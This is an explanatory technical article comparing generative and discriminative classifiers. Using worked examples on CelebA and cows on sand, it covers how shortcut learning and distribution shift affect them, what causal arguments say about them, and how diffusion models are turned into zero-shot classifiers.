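# Generative and discriminative training compared: shortcuts, distribution shift and causal structure

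## Two ways to learn a classifier, and the claim about shortcuts

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a comment on a website, to one of a fixed set of classes. Machine learning has two ways of building one from labelled examples. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of the inputs within each class, together with p(y), the share of each class in the data, and obtains the label from these by Bayes' rule:

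p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so the classifier can pick the class with the largest p(x|y) · p(y) without computing p(x). The class-conditional likelihood p(x|y) is the probability that the model assigns to the input x under class y, or the probability density if the data are continuous, such as pixel intensities.

Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative. These classifiers are known to rely often on features that happen to accompany a label in the training data, and to fail when those features no longer accompany it. Some researchers report that generative classifiers have this problem less, and some attribute the difference to causality.

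### One photograph, classified by both routes

CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs, and a common exercise on it is to predict whether the person is blond. The photographs also carry a label for gender, and the two labels go together. The group sizes, from *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on robustness to changes in such groups, are:

| Group | Training photographs | Test photographs |
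|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

Suppose a classifier's only inputs for each photograph are whether the person is a man and whether a crude detector finds light hair. The detector fires for 90% of blond people and 10% of everyone else, and these invented rates are the same for men and women. Now suppose the detector fires for a man.

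A generative classifier uses how common each class is and how often each feature occurs within it. In the training photographs, 14.91% of people are blond. Men make up 5.72% of the blond people and 48.28% of the others. Multiplying the share of the class, the detector's rate and the share of men gives 0.1491 × 0.9 × 0.0572 = 0.0077 for "blond" and 0.8509 × 0.1 × 0.4828 = 0.0411 for "not blond". The probability of "blond" is therefore 0.0077 / (0.0077 + 0.0411), or about 16%, so the classifier predicts "not blond". Multiplying the features' probabilities treats the features as independent within each class, which is the assumption behind naive Bayes, probably the best-known generative classifier.

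Logistic regression, the usual discriminative partner of naive Bayes, skips the question of what blond people look like. It gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up:

log [p(blond|x) / p(not blond|x)] = b0 + b1 · (light hair) + b2 · (man)

Training adjusts the three weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. With enough photographs of this kind, the weights settle near −3.34, 4.39 and −2.73. For the man in the example, the sum is −1.68, which again gives a probability of 16%.

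The two routes agree because Bayes' rule is an identity, so two classifiers that have both learned the training distribution exactly must give the same answer. That answer is poor because it depends on gender. For a woman with the same detector reading, both routes give a 74% probability of "blond", so being a man is enough to change the prediction to "not blond". A perfectly trained generative classifier uses gender just as much as a discriminative one. If generative classifiers hold up better in practice, the reason must be imperfect learning, whether from limited data, models that cannot represent the true distribution, or training that neglects some of the features.

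The two kinds are also less distinct than the textbook definitions suggest. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) derives logistic regression as a special case of naive Bayes and concludes that the usual definitions produce overlapping families. In the experiments on shortcuts, the two differ mostly in whether they are trained to predict the label or the input.

### From Fisher's discriminant to diffusion models

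Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace generative classifiers back at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936, whose modern form models each class as a Gaussian distribution. Naive Bayes came later. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared it with logistic regression and found that naive Bayes can approach its final error with far fewer examples, although that final error is higher. Such comparisons were rarely made for photographs, because nobody had a good enough model of what photographs look like. Discriminative networks took over after AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. A few groups kept working on generative classifiers; *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), for instance, replaced naive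 Bayes with deep generative models. Interest returned in 2023 with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. An earlier team that included Li and Pathak turned these models into classifiers that choose the class under which the model removes added noise best, as did Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, extended the approach to Parti, an autoregressive image generator, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens, each predicted from those before it. Li, Kumar and Pathak extended it to text, and *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) continues the work on autoregressive image models.

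### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

In the CelebA exercise, hair colour is the core feature because it determines the correct label both in the training data and elsewhere. Gender is a spurious feature. *DDB* (2025), a paper on spurious correlations, notes that gender correlates with the label only because most blond people in this dataset are women with long hair. Hair length is spurious for the same reason.

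A model may not use every correlation in the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, uses one step to look for attributes that correlate with a label and another to look for the subset that the trained model relies on. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut, and it works only while that feature remains correlated with the label.

The two-fact classifier above has learned a shortcut. It answers "blond" for women with light hair and "not blond" for every man, whatever the hair detector reads. On photographs with the same mix as the training set, this rule is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 90% for a rule that uses only the hair detector. But it misclassifies every blond man.

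This is why an ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some work only on the training data, and others also work on new data from the same source. A shortcut is in the second group, but unlike the rule the designer intended, it fails on data from elsewhere. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. It did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer predicted the class.

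### Two kinds of shift

Any difference between the training data and the test data is a distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which presents ten datasets with shifts from real applications, distinguishes two kinds. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in different proportions. For CelebA, an example would be a test set with as many blond men as blond women. In a domain shift, the test data come from a source that was absent in training. One WILDS dataset, for instance, trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and tests it on slides from another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier for X-rays that failed badly under such a shift. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

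For subpopulation shift, a decomposition from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, shows where the damage occurs. They use Bayes' rule to split p(y|x) into a factor for the core features, a factor for attributes such as gender, and the share of the class:

p(y|x) = [p(core|y) / p(core)] · [p(attribute|y, core) / p(attribute|core)] · p(y)

In the CelebA example, the odds of "blond" against "not blond" split into factors in the same way. The light-hair reading multiplies the odds by 9, gender multiplies them by 0.118 for a man and 1.82 for a woman, and the scarcity of blond people multiplies them by 0.175. In a test set with four groups of equal size, the gender and class factors would both be 1, and the correct probability would be 90% for both men and women. A classifier trained on the original photographs would still apply the old factors. CelebA combines a spurious correlation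 with a class imbalance, and Yang and colleagues list it as both.

### Measuring the damage

Average accuracy barely reflects the problem, because the 180 blond men are under 1% of the CelebA test photographs. A classifier could get all of them wrong and still score above 99%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is a combination of label and spurious feature. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard image network trained on CelebA in the ordinary way got 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. On the training photographs, the same network reached 99.9% even on its worst group, so it had fitted the rare cases without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

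Discriminative classifiers can do better than that 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% by training on the loss of the worst group, with a heavy penalty on large weights. However, their method needs a gender label for every training photograph, and someone has to know beforehand that gender is the feature to watch. A generative classifier that didn't need such labels would be useful even if its worst-group accuracy were no higher. Comparisons on this dataset need caution, because one photograph in a group of 180 changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

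A model can also score well after a shift simply because it is a better model all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The latter has the higher accuracy after the shift and has lost far more on the way. To separate robustness from general quality, they plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary image classifiers before and after a shift, fitted a line, and measured how far any other model lies above it. The result is effective robustness:

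ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the line predicts after the shift. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% before the shift score 70% after it, and those that score 90% before score 80% after. Then the model that went from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points, and the one that went from 90% to 76% has −4 points.

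Taori and colleagues point out that a change to a model can raise ρ while lowering accuracy both before and after the shift. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data. Few of the 204 models they tested did well on both measures, and the only thing that helped across several natural shifts was larger and more diverse training data. Any advantage of generative classifiers should be judged against these results.

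### Three separate claims

Discussions of generative classifiers often run three claims together. They need different evidence, and each gets its own test below.

The robustness claim is that generative classifiers do better than discriminative ones when the data change. Li and colleagues report that generative classifiers were more accurate after the shift on all five benchmarks. Such comparisons can settle the claim if the models match in size, training data and exposure to noise. Otherwise, something other than the generative objective may explain the gain. Li and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work in which large pretrained image generators were robust to distorted images. That robustness might have come from extra training data or from the noise that diffusion training adds. In that case, generative classifiers would still be more robust, but neither of the explanations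 below would be right.

Discriminative learning, according to Geirhos and colleagues, uses any feature that suffices to tell the classes apart in the dataset, without modelling what a realistic example looks like. Li and colleagues argue that a generative classifier has to account for everything in the image, so it cannot learn only gender and must eventually learn hair colour too. This argument is incomplete, because the naive Bayes classifier in the CelebA calculation modelled both features and still classified every man as non-blond. Li and colleagues therefore add the hypothesis that generative training favours the features that agree with the label most consistently. If the hair detector's rates were 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, the classifier would give the same man a 67% probability of being blond, even with the same gender imbalance. Logistic regression would also reach 67%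 given enough data, so the dispute is about which kind of training gets there sooner, or at all.

The most ambitious claim is that generative classifiers are robust because they have learned the causal factorization of the data, in which each variable depends only on its direct causes. In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) treat an image as the effect of its class and of other causes, such as handwriting style or the position of a digit. Moving the digit does not change how the class affects the image, so a classifier that has learned this mechanism can keep it and adjust the rest.

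Learning p(x|y) is not by itself evidence that a model has learned causal structure. Any joint distribution can be factored as either p(y) · p(x|y) or p(x) · p(y|x), whichever way causation runs. In CelebA, where the label is hair color, p(x|y) depends on the share of men among blond people, because gender shows in the photograph, so p(x|y) changes when that share does. To stay accurate under such a shift, a model must represent hair and gender separately. Zhang and colleagues built in this kind of separation by taking the causal graph as given and assigning class, style and manipulation to separate parts of the network. An image generator trained only on photographs and labels may or may not learn it.

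## The causal argument: labels as causes, images as effects

Much of the causal case for generative classifiers builds on a paper about learning in general. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that a learning problem changes depending on whether the input causes the output or the output causes the input. They consider a cause C and an effect E, where the effect is a function of the cause and some independent noise N:

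E = φ(C, N)

The function and the noise together determine p(E|C), which Schölkopf and colleagues call the mechanism. They assume that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause carry no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. This assumption is now known as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In one of their examples, gene splicing, the basic machinery is plausibly the same across species even though the genomes differ, so a model of that machinery should still be useful on a new species.

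Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effect. Predicting splicing patterns from genomes is causal because the input is the cause. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement, which produces the image. The class y causes the image x, so p(x|y) is the mechanism and should stay the same when p(y) changes. Discriminative classifiers learn p(y|x), which depends on both the mechanism and p(y), so it changes whenever the digits' frequencies do. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling p(x|y) first and then applying Bayes' rule, as a generative classifier does.

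They illustrate the asymmetry with an effect X produced by adding noise N to a cause Y, so that X = Y + N. Suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 1 and N is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The average X for a given Y is Y + 0.25 however Y is distributed, but the average Y for a given X depends on that distribution. If X = 1.2, Y must lie between 0.7 and 1, with an average of 0.85. If Y were instead uniform between 0 and 2, the same X would put Y between 0.7 and 1.2, with an average of 0.95.

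The principle also has a consequence for unlabelled data, even without distribution shift. Unlabelled inputs carry information only about p(x). If x is the cause, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so adding unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set should not help, though it can help if x is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with results from three earlier studies and found support for it, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for language data. These results are decent evidence that causal direction matters to learning, but they don't show whether a generative classifier is robust.

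### A cow on sand

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no unobserved variable influences both the cause and the effect. Photographs often violate this assumption. Consider a dataset with equal numbers of cows and camels, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The location affects both which animal is in the picture and what is behind it. Writing b for the background, the class-conditional likelihood is a sum:

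p(x|y) = Σ_b p(x|y, b) · p(b|y)

The factor p(x|y, b) describes what a photograph of a given animal against a given background looks like, and is a good candidate for a stable mechanism. The factor p(b|y) describes how often each background occurs with each animal in this particular dataset. Because p(x|y) depends on both factors, a model fitted to it learns the correlation between class and background, as with hair and gender in CelebA. Even if p(b|y) is also a mechanism, because the class influences the background when farmers put cows on grass, it can be different in a zoo or another country, and p(x|y) then changes too.

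Suppose the animal's shape matches its class 90% of the time, the background matches 95% of the time, and the two are independent within each class. These rates are invented. A classifier now receives a picture with a cow's shape on sand. The likelihoods are

p(x|cow) = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
p(x|camel) = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

With equal priors, the probability of "cow" is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32, so the classifier predicts "camel". If the background is independent of the class and each background has probability 0.5 for both animals, the probability of "cow" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90.

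When shape and background disagree, the classifier fitted to the original photographs always follows the background, because the background is more reliable there. This classifier is right 95% of the time on photographs like those in the training set and 50% of the time once backgrounds are random. A classifier that uses only the shape would be right 90% of the time on both.

### Why exact models agree

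An exact classifier of either kind gives the cow on sand 0.32, for the same reason that the two routes agreed on the CelebA photographs. The proof is short. Let p(x, y) be the distribution that the training data come from. Call a generative classifier exact if its class-conditional likelihood and its class shares equal the true p(x|y) and p(y). Call a discriminative classifier exact if its output equals the true p(y|x) for every input that can occur, meaning every x with p(x) > 0. For such an input, the exact generative classifier computes

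p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ_y′ p(x|y′) · p(y′) = p(x, y) / p(x) = p(y|x)

which is the output of the exact discriminative classifier. The derivation uses only the rules of probability, so causal structure plays no part in it. For inputs that never occur in training, such as a cow on the moon, p(y|x) is undefined, and each classifier's answer depends on how its model extrapolates.

If two trained classifiers disagree on inputs that can occur in training, the reason is therefore that learning was imperfect or that a classifier uses a score other than the likelihood, as diffusion classifiers often do. Learning can be imperfect because there is too little data or because the model family cannot represent the true distribution (misspecification), for example. None of these reasons is causal in itself.

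*Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (2018) points out that fitting a misspecified generative model by maximum likelihood can give a suboptimal classifier even when the model family contains the best decision rule. Methods that search for the decision rule directly don't have this problem.

The causal direction can still influence which imperfect model one ends up with. *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, by Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues, applies a causal version of maximum entropy to a yes-or-no target and two continuous predictors. If all the pairwise distributions are known, the solution is logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, when the predictors are assumed to cause the target, and linear discriminant analysis, a generative one, when the target is assumed to cause the predictors.

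Blöbaum, Shimizu and Washio (2015), in *Discriminative and Generative Models in Causal and Anticausal Settings*, had already combined the generative/discriminative distinction with the causal/anticausal one. Blöbaum's doctoral thesis, *Study on Asymmetries in Causal and Anticausal Predictions* (2019), attributes differences in accuracy between generative and discriminative classifiers to the causal relation between input and label. It also proves that, for nearly deterministic nonlinear relationships and under the independence assumption, the expected regression error is smaller when predicting the effect from the cause. The gap can be small, as in one simulation in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016), where the errors were about 0.0057 in the causal direction and 0.0064 in the anticausal direction. These results compare the two directions on data that do not shift,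 so they can't explain robustness to distribution shift by themselves.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set, which is worse than guessing.

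An exact generative classifier trained on the same pooled images would have failed too. Across the two training sets, the colour is right 85% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of a label by 5.7, while the shape multiplies them by 3. The classifier would therefore follow the colour whenever the two conflict. Arjovsky and colleagues' method reached 66.9% on the test set, close to the 73.0% of a network given only greyscale images. It used extra information about which training set each image came from to look for a predictor that worked equally well in both.

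### Swapping the prior

A change in the class shares is the case where the generative factorization pays off as Schölkopf and colleagues intended. Suppose that new photographs show cows 80% of the time, and that each animal still appears against the same backgrounds as before. Then p(x|y) is unchanged, and the classifier only needs the new prior p′(y):

p′(y|x) = p(x|y) · p′(y) / Σ_y′ p(x|y′) · p′(y′)

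For the cow on sand, this gives 0.045 × 0.8 = 0.036 for "cow" and 0.095 × 0.2 = 0.019 for "camel". The probability of "cow" rises from 0.32 to 0.65, so the answer changes from "camel" to "cow". An uncorrected discriminative classifier still gives "cow" a probability of 0.32.

The discriminative classifier's output can also be corrected to 0.65, by multiplying each class probability by p′(y)/p(y), the ratio of new to old class shares, and rescaling the results to sum to one. The generative classifier is easier to correct because its prior is a separate part, but it contains no extra information if the training shares are known.

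Both need the new class shares. Schölkopf and colleagues first assume a sample of new labels to estimate them from. Unlabelled new images are also enough to recover the shares if nothing else has changed and no two different mixtures of the classes produce the same distribution of images. If backgrounds have changed too, updating the prior will not correct the classifier. For example, if cows and camels remain equally common and only the backgrounds become random, the prior stays at one half, and the classifier still gives the cow on sand a 0.32 probability of being a cow when the correct probability is 0.90.

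### Do labels cause images?

The argument so far treats the class as a cause of the image. In most image datasets, however, the label came from the image, because an annotator looked at a photograph and wrote the label down. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two fictional graduate students discuss this. One recalls Schölkopf's view that digit recognition is anticausal. The other replies that most supervised learning problems, including image classification, are causal, because the model predicts human annotations from pixels. If annotators agree with one another and work the same way everywhere, p(y|x) is a stable mechanism and the right target for ordinary discriminative training.

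The dialogue allows for exceptions. If the input is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy of the same patient, nobody produced the label by looking at the image, so the problem may be anticausal.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, argue that neither the label nor the image causes the other. They consider a photographer who takes a picture and labels it. Distracting the photographer so that the label comes out wrong doesn't alter the picture, so the label is not a cause of the image. Breaking a sensor in the camera alters the picture but not the photographer's label, so the image is not a cause of the label. Both are effects of something in the scene, such as the object's shape. The example depends on the photographer having seen the scene, though, since a broken sensor would affect the label given by an annotator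 who has only the file.

Part of the disagreement is about what y stands for. The label y causes the image if it means the kind of animal in front of the camera, but the image causes y if it means the word an annotator typed. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes a process in which variables in nature, such as colour, light and angle, produce the image, and people then annotate it. When the annotators are nearly always right, the two meanings of y nearly always match in the data, and both p(x|y) and p(y|x) can be stable at once.

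This weakens the causal argument for generative classifiers more than the choice of arrow does. The cow on sand was misclassified because the shape was wrong one time in ten, so the background could outweigh it. If the shape matched the class 99.99% of the time, it would multiply the odds of "cow" by 9,999 while the sand divided them by 19, giving a probability of 0.998 for "cow". An exact classifier of either kind would then be right. People easily recognise a cow on a beach, so for clear photographs the true p(y|x) hardly depends on the background. A network that gets such photographs wrong has failed to learn p(y|x), and the reasons must lie in the data and the training.

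The dialogue suggests that a classifier may fail because the test images lie outside the range of the training images, there are too few examples, or the model has too little capacity. Training also tends to find simple solutions when there are many parameters and few examples, and a large green texture is simpler to detect than a cow.

The causal direction matters more when images are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues show a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or a 5, and a drawing of a staircase where either of two surfaces could be nearer. Several causes fit such an image, so the best guess depends on how common each cause is, which can differ between data sources. When it does, a fixed p(y|x) will be wrong for some sources, but the process that turns causes into images may stay the same.

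### Checking a guess against a causal model

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, draw a stronger conclusion from the asymmetry. They distinguish weak generalization, to new data from the same distribution, from strong generalization, to inputs outside the range seen in training. The principle of independent mechanisms gives some reason to hope for strong generalization when predicting effects from causes, but not when predicting causes from effects. Even well-behaved functions can be hard to invert. Multiplying two primes is easy, for example, but no efficient method is known for recovering them from the product.

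The proposed remedy is a search in which an anticausal model suggests causes and a causal model checks whether those causes would produce the observation. In the simplest version, the causal model f is deterministic and the list of possible causes is finite. One runs f on each cause until the output matches the observation. If none matches, no cause on the list explains it. To classify a photograph of a cat, one could run a photorealistic renderer over a large library of objects from all angles until it reproduces the photograph, and then return the name of the object.

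Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that such a procedure "cannot be fooled", even by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. This conclusion rests on strong assumptions: the causal model is known and correct, the list of causes is complete, and causes with different labels produce different effects. For the digit that could be a 3 or a 5, the last assumption fails, and the search would return whichever cause came first. Kilbertus and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could exploit flaws in a renderer, and that with infinitely many causes the search may never end.

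They read Bayes' rule as a search of this kind, which draws causes from the prior, runs the mechanism forward, and keeps the causes likely to produce the observation. A generative classifier does something similar with very few candidate causes. For the cow on sand, it compares p(x|cow) with p(x|camel).

The fitted likelihood differs from a search over rendered scenes in how it handles the background. A class label doesn't specify the pose, lighting or background, so the fitted likelihood averages over them using their frequencies in the training data. It gives a picture of a cow on sand a low value under "cow" because few training cows stood on sand. The search would include a cow on sand as a candidate and accept it if the rendering matched the picture. It can do this because it treats the background as a separate cause, which nothing in fitting p(x|y) alone requires.

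Kilbertus and colleagues report no new experiments and rely on published work. In one example, physicists estimated the masses and spins of merging black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of parameter settings and matching them with the recorded signal. The causal model was known in that case, but for photographs one would first have to learn it. Kilbertus and colleagues also acknowledge that recovering only a high-level property, such as which digit someone wrote, can be much easier than recovering the full cause, which is one reason ordinary classifiers work as well as they do.

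### Models with separate parts for class and background

Some researchers build the separation into the model. Liu and colleagues' causal semantic generative model has two hidden factors: s for what determines the label, such as an object's shape, and v for other variation, such as the background or position. The image depends on both factors, and the label depends only on s. The two factors may be correlated, and their joint distribution p(s, v) changes between sources of data, while the processes that produce the image, p(x|s, v), and the label, p(y|s), stay fixed.

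For unfamiliar test data, one version of the model replaces p(s, v) with p(s) · p(v), which keeps the frequency of each value but drops the correlation between s and v. In the cow example, this changes the result from 0.32 to 0.90. The replacement is possible only because the model has separate variables for the two factors.

Nothing guarantees in general that training will sort shape into s and background into v. Liu and colleagues prove that it will under the following conditions:

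- The image is a one-to-one function of s and v plus independent noise, and different values of s lead to different label probabilities.
- The correlation between s and v in the training data is not perfect. If every desk stood in an office and every bed in a bedroom, nothing in the data would show whether the label named the furniture or the room.
- The noise is very small or has a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian.
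- The model matches the training distribution exactly, which presupposes unlimited data.

The learned s then contains the same information as the true s, with none of v mixed in. Intuitively, mixing some background into s would make s a noisier guide to the label, so the model would no longer fit the data. In the cow example, the background helped because the shape was unreliable. Here the label depends on s alone, and if the image reveals s almost perfectly, the background adds little. Liu and colleagues also bound the error after a shift. The bound grows with the noise in the image and with how much p(s, v) has changed.

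One test of the causal semantic model used images of the digits 0 and 1. In training, the zeros were shifted about five pixels to one side and the ones about five pixels to the other, so position predicted the class. On unshifted test digits, an ordinary classifier got 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. The causal semantic model got 81.4%, or 82.6% with the independent prior. When it also used unlabelled test images to learn the new p(s, v), it got 97.6%. Four standard methods that also used unlabelled test images got between 40% and 42%. When the test digits were shifted at random, the improvement was smaller, with the ordinary classifier getting 47.8% and the model with the independent prior getting 62.3%.

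The advantage is smaller on real pictures. Liu and colleagues used PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, training models on three styles and testing them on the fourth. The independent-prior version improved on the ordinary classifier by 6.7 points on cartoons (84.6% against 77.9%) and by half a point on art. A variant with a single hidden factor in place of s and v did worse than the full model in every test. This is the most useful comparison here, because both models are generative and only the full model separates s from v. The result doesn't transfer directly to plain generative classifiers, because the training objective also includes the usual discriminative loss, and Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the generative part.

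Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, separate the parts of an image more literally. Their generator has one network for the object's outline, one for its texture and one for the background. A fixed formula combines them:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

Here m is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, f is the texture, b is the background, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each network receives its own class label, so the generator can produce a strawberry-textured ostrich on a diving background. Sauer and Geiger call such images counterfactual. They use them to train an ordinary discriminative classifier to predict the outline's class regardless of texture and background, rather than classifying with the generator itself.

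They also explain why an unstructured generator is not enough. If every zero in the training data is red, a variational autoencoder, a common type of generative model, cannot produce a green zero, even if it is designed to separate factors. Their experiments on handwritten digits are consistent with this. Colours or textures matched the digit's class at least 90% of the time in the training data but were random in the test data, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

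| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plus images from an ordinary generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Plus counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Images from an ordinary generator barely helped, because they reproduced the correlation along with everything else.

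For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Sauer and Geiger relied much more on existing models. They started from BigGAN, an image generator, and took the masks from a network already trained to find the main object in a picture. They tested the resulting classifier on images that combine one object's outline with another's texture. The part trained on outlines chose the outline's class in 54.8% of the decisions that matched either the outline or the texture, compared with 21.4% for a standard network. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

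They also measured dependence on the background as the drop in accuracy when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of ones typical of their class. This gap narrowed from 7.3 to 3.3 points, mostly because accuracy on typical backgrounds fell from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 78.9% to 80.1%.

Sauer and Geiger assume that the causal structure is known, which they describe as a stronger assumption than usual. The method also needs a single object in front of a clear background, so it doesn't suit crowded scenes or medical images. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), calls the approach computationally demanding and hard to generalize because it relies on BigGAN. Sauer and Geiger trained their network on a single graphics card within 12 hours, but only because BigGAN had already been trained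 on 512 specialised processor cores for up to two days.

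## How a generative model is turned into a classifier

Sauer and Geiger used their generator to make training images for an ordinary classifier. A generator can also classify images itself if it provides p(x|y) for each class. Diffusion models give only a lower bound on this quantity, and the autoregressive image models discussed below compute it for a compressed version of the image. Classifiers built from these models therefore use approximations, and the choice of approximation can change accuracy by several percentage points.

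### Removing noise under each candidate class

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, proposed the diffusion classifier at almost the same time. Both start from a finished diffusion model. Training such a model means adding random noise to images and teaching a network to predict the noise. There are typically 1,000 noise levels, and the noisy version of an image x at level t is

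x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. The network receives x_t, the level t and a class or text description, and its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise.

To classify an image, one reuses the same loss:

1. Draw a noise level and some noise at random, and mix the noise into the image.
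2. Run the network once for each candidate class and record the squared error of each prediction.
3. Repeat with new draws and average the errors for each class.
4. Choose the class with the lowest average.

With N draws, the predicted class is

ŷ = argmin_y (1/N) Σ_i ‖ε_i − ε_θ(x_{t_i}, y)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and argmin picks the class with the smallest value. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, the description "Great Pyrenees" should help the network tell dog from noise a little better than "Samoyed", another white breed.

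The class can be a number, as in DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, it is a text prompt like "a photo of a Samoyed", so the model can classify images without a labelled training set for those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Both models add the noise to a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, and any detail lost in that step cannot affect the score.

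### From the likelihood to a squared error

A diffusion model defines p(x|y) by averaging over every sequence of noisy images that could lead to x, which is impossible to compute. Training relies instead on the variational lower bound, a quantity that can never exceed log p(x|y). Leaving out one small term, it is

log p(x|y) ≥ −E_ε [ Σ_t w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖² ] + C

E_ε is the average over random noise, and C is the same for every class. The noise-level weights w_t determine how much the errors at each level count, and the mathematics of the bound fixes their values. Li and colleagues set them all to 1, which turns the bound into the average error above, apart from scale and the constant. If all classes are equally common, they then take the probability of each class to be

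p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_y′ exp(−e_y′)

where e_y is the average error under class y.

Even with the correct weights, the class with the highest bound may not have the highest likelihood, because the bound may lie further below log p(x|y) for one class than for another. Weights of 1 also change the scale of the score. This matters for the prior swap described earlier, because adding log p′(y) gives the right correction only if the score is a log-probability. Clark and Jaini found that probabilities computed from their noisy error estimates did not match how often the classifier was right, and that the number of network evaluations needed to rule out the other classes was a better guide to confidence.

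### Sharing the noise and dropping classes

These averages are very noisy. Li and colleagues report that even thousands of draws per class do not separate the classes reliably if each class gets its own noise. The error for the Great Pyrenees photograph varied widely between draws, but the difference in error between the two descriptions varied much less. Both teams therefore use the same draws for every class, as in a paired statistical test.

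Suppose the errors under two classes each have a variance of 100 and, when the noise is shared, a correlation of 0.99. The variance of their difference is 100 + 100 = 200 with separate noise and 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.99 × 100 = 2 with shared noise. Shared noise therefore needs one hundredth as many draws for the same precision. These numbers are invented, but Clark and Jaini measured a reduction of about that size on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

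Both teams also drop unlikely classes early. Li and colleagues do this in fixed stages. On ImageNet, they start with 50 draws for each of the 1,000 classes, then raise the total to 100 draws for the best 500 classes, 500 draws for the best 50, and 1,000 draws for the best 10. This takes 100,000 network evaluations per image instead of a million, but with Stable Diffusion it still took about 1,000 seconds per image on one graphics card. Clark and Jaini drop a class once it has had at least 20 draws and a paired t-test indicates that it is unlikely to overtake the leading class, which cut computation by a further factor of 8 to 10.

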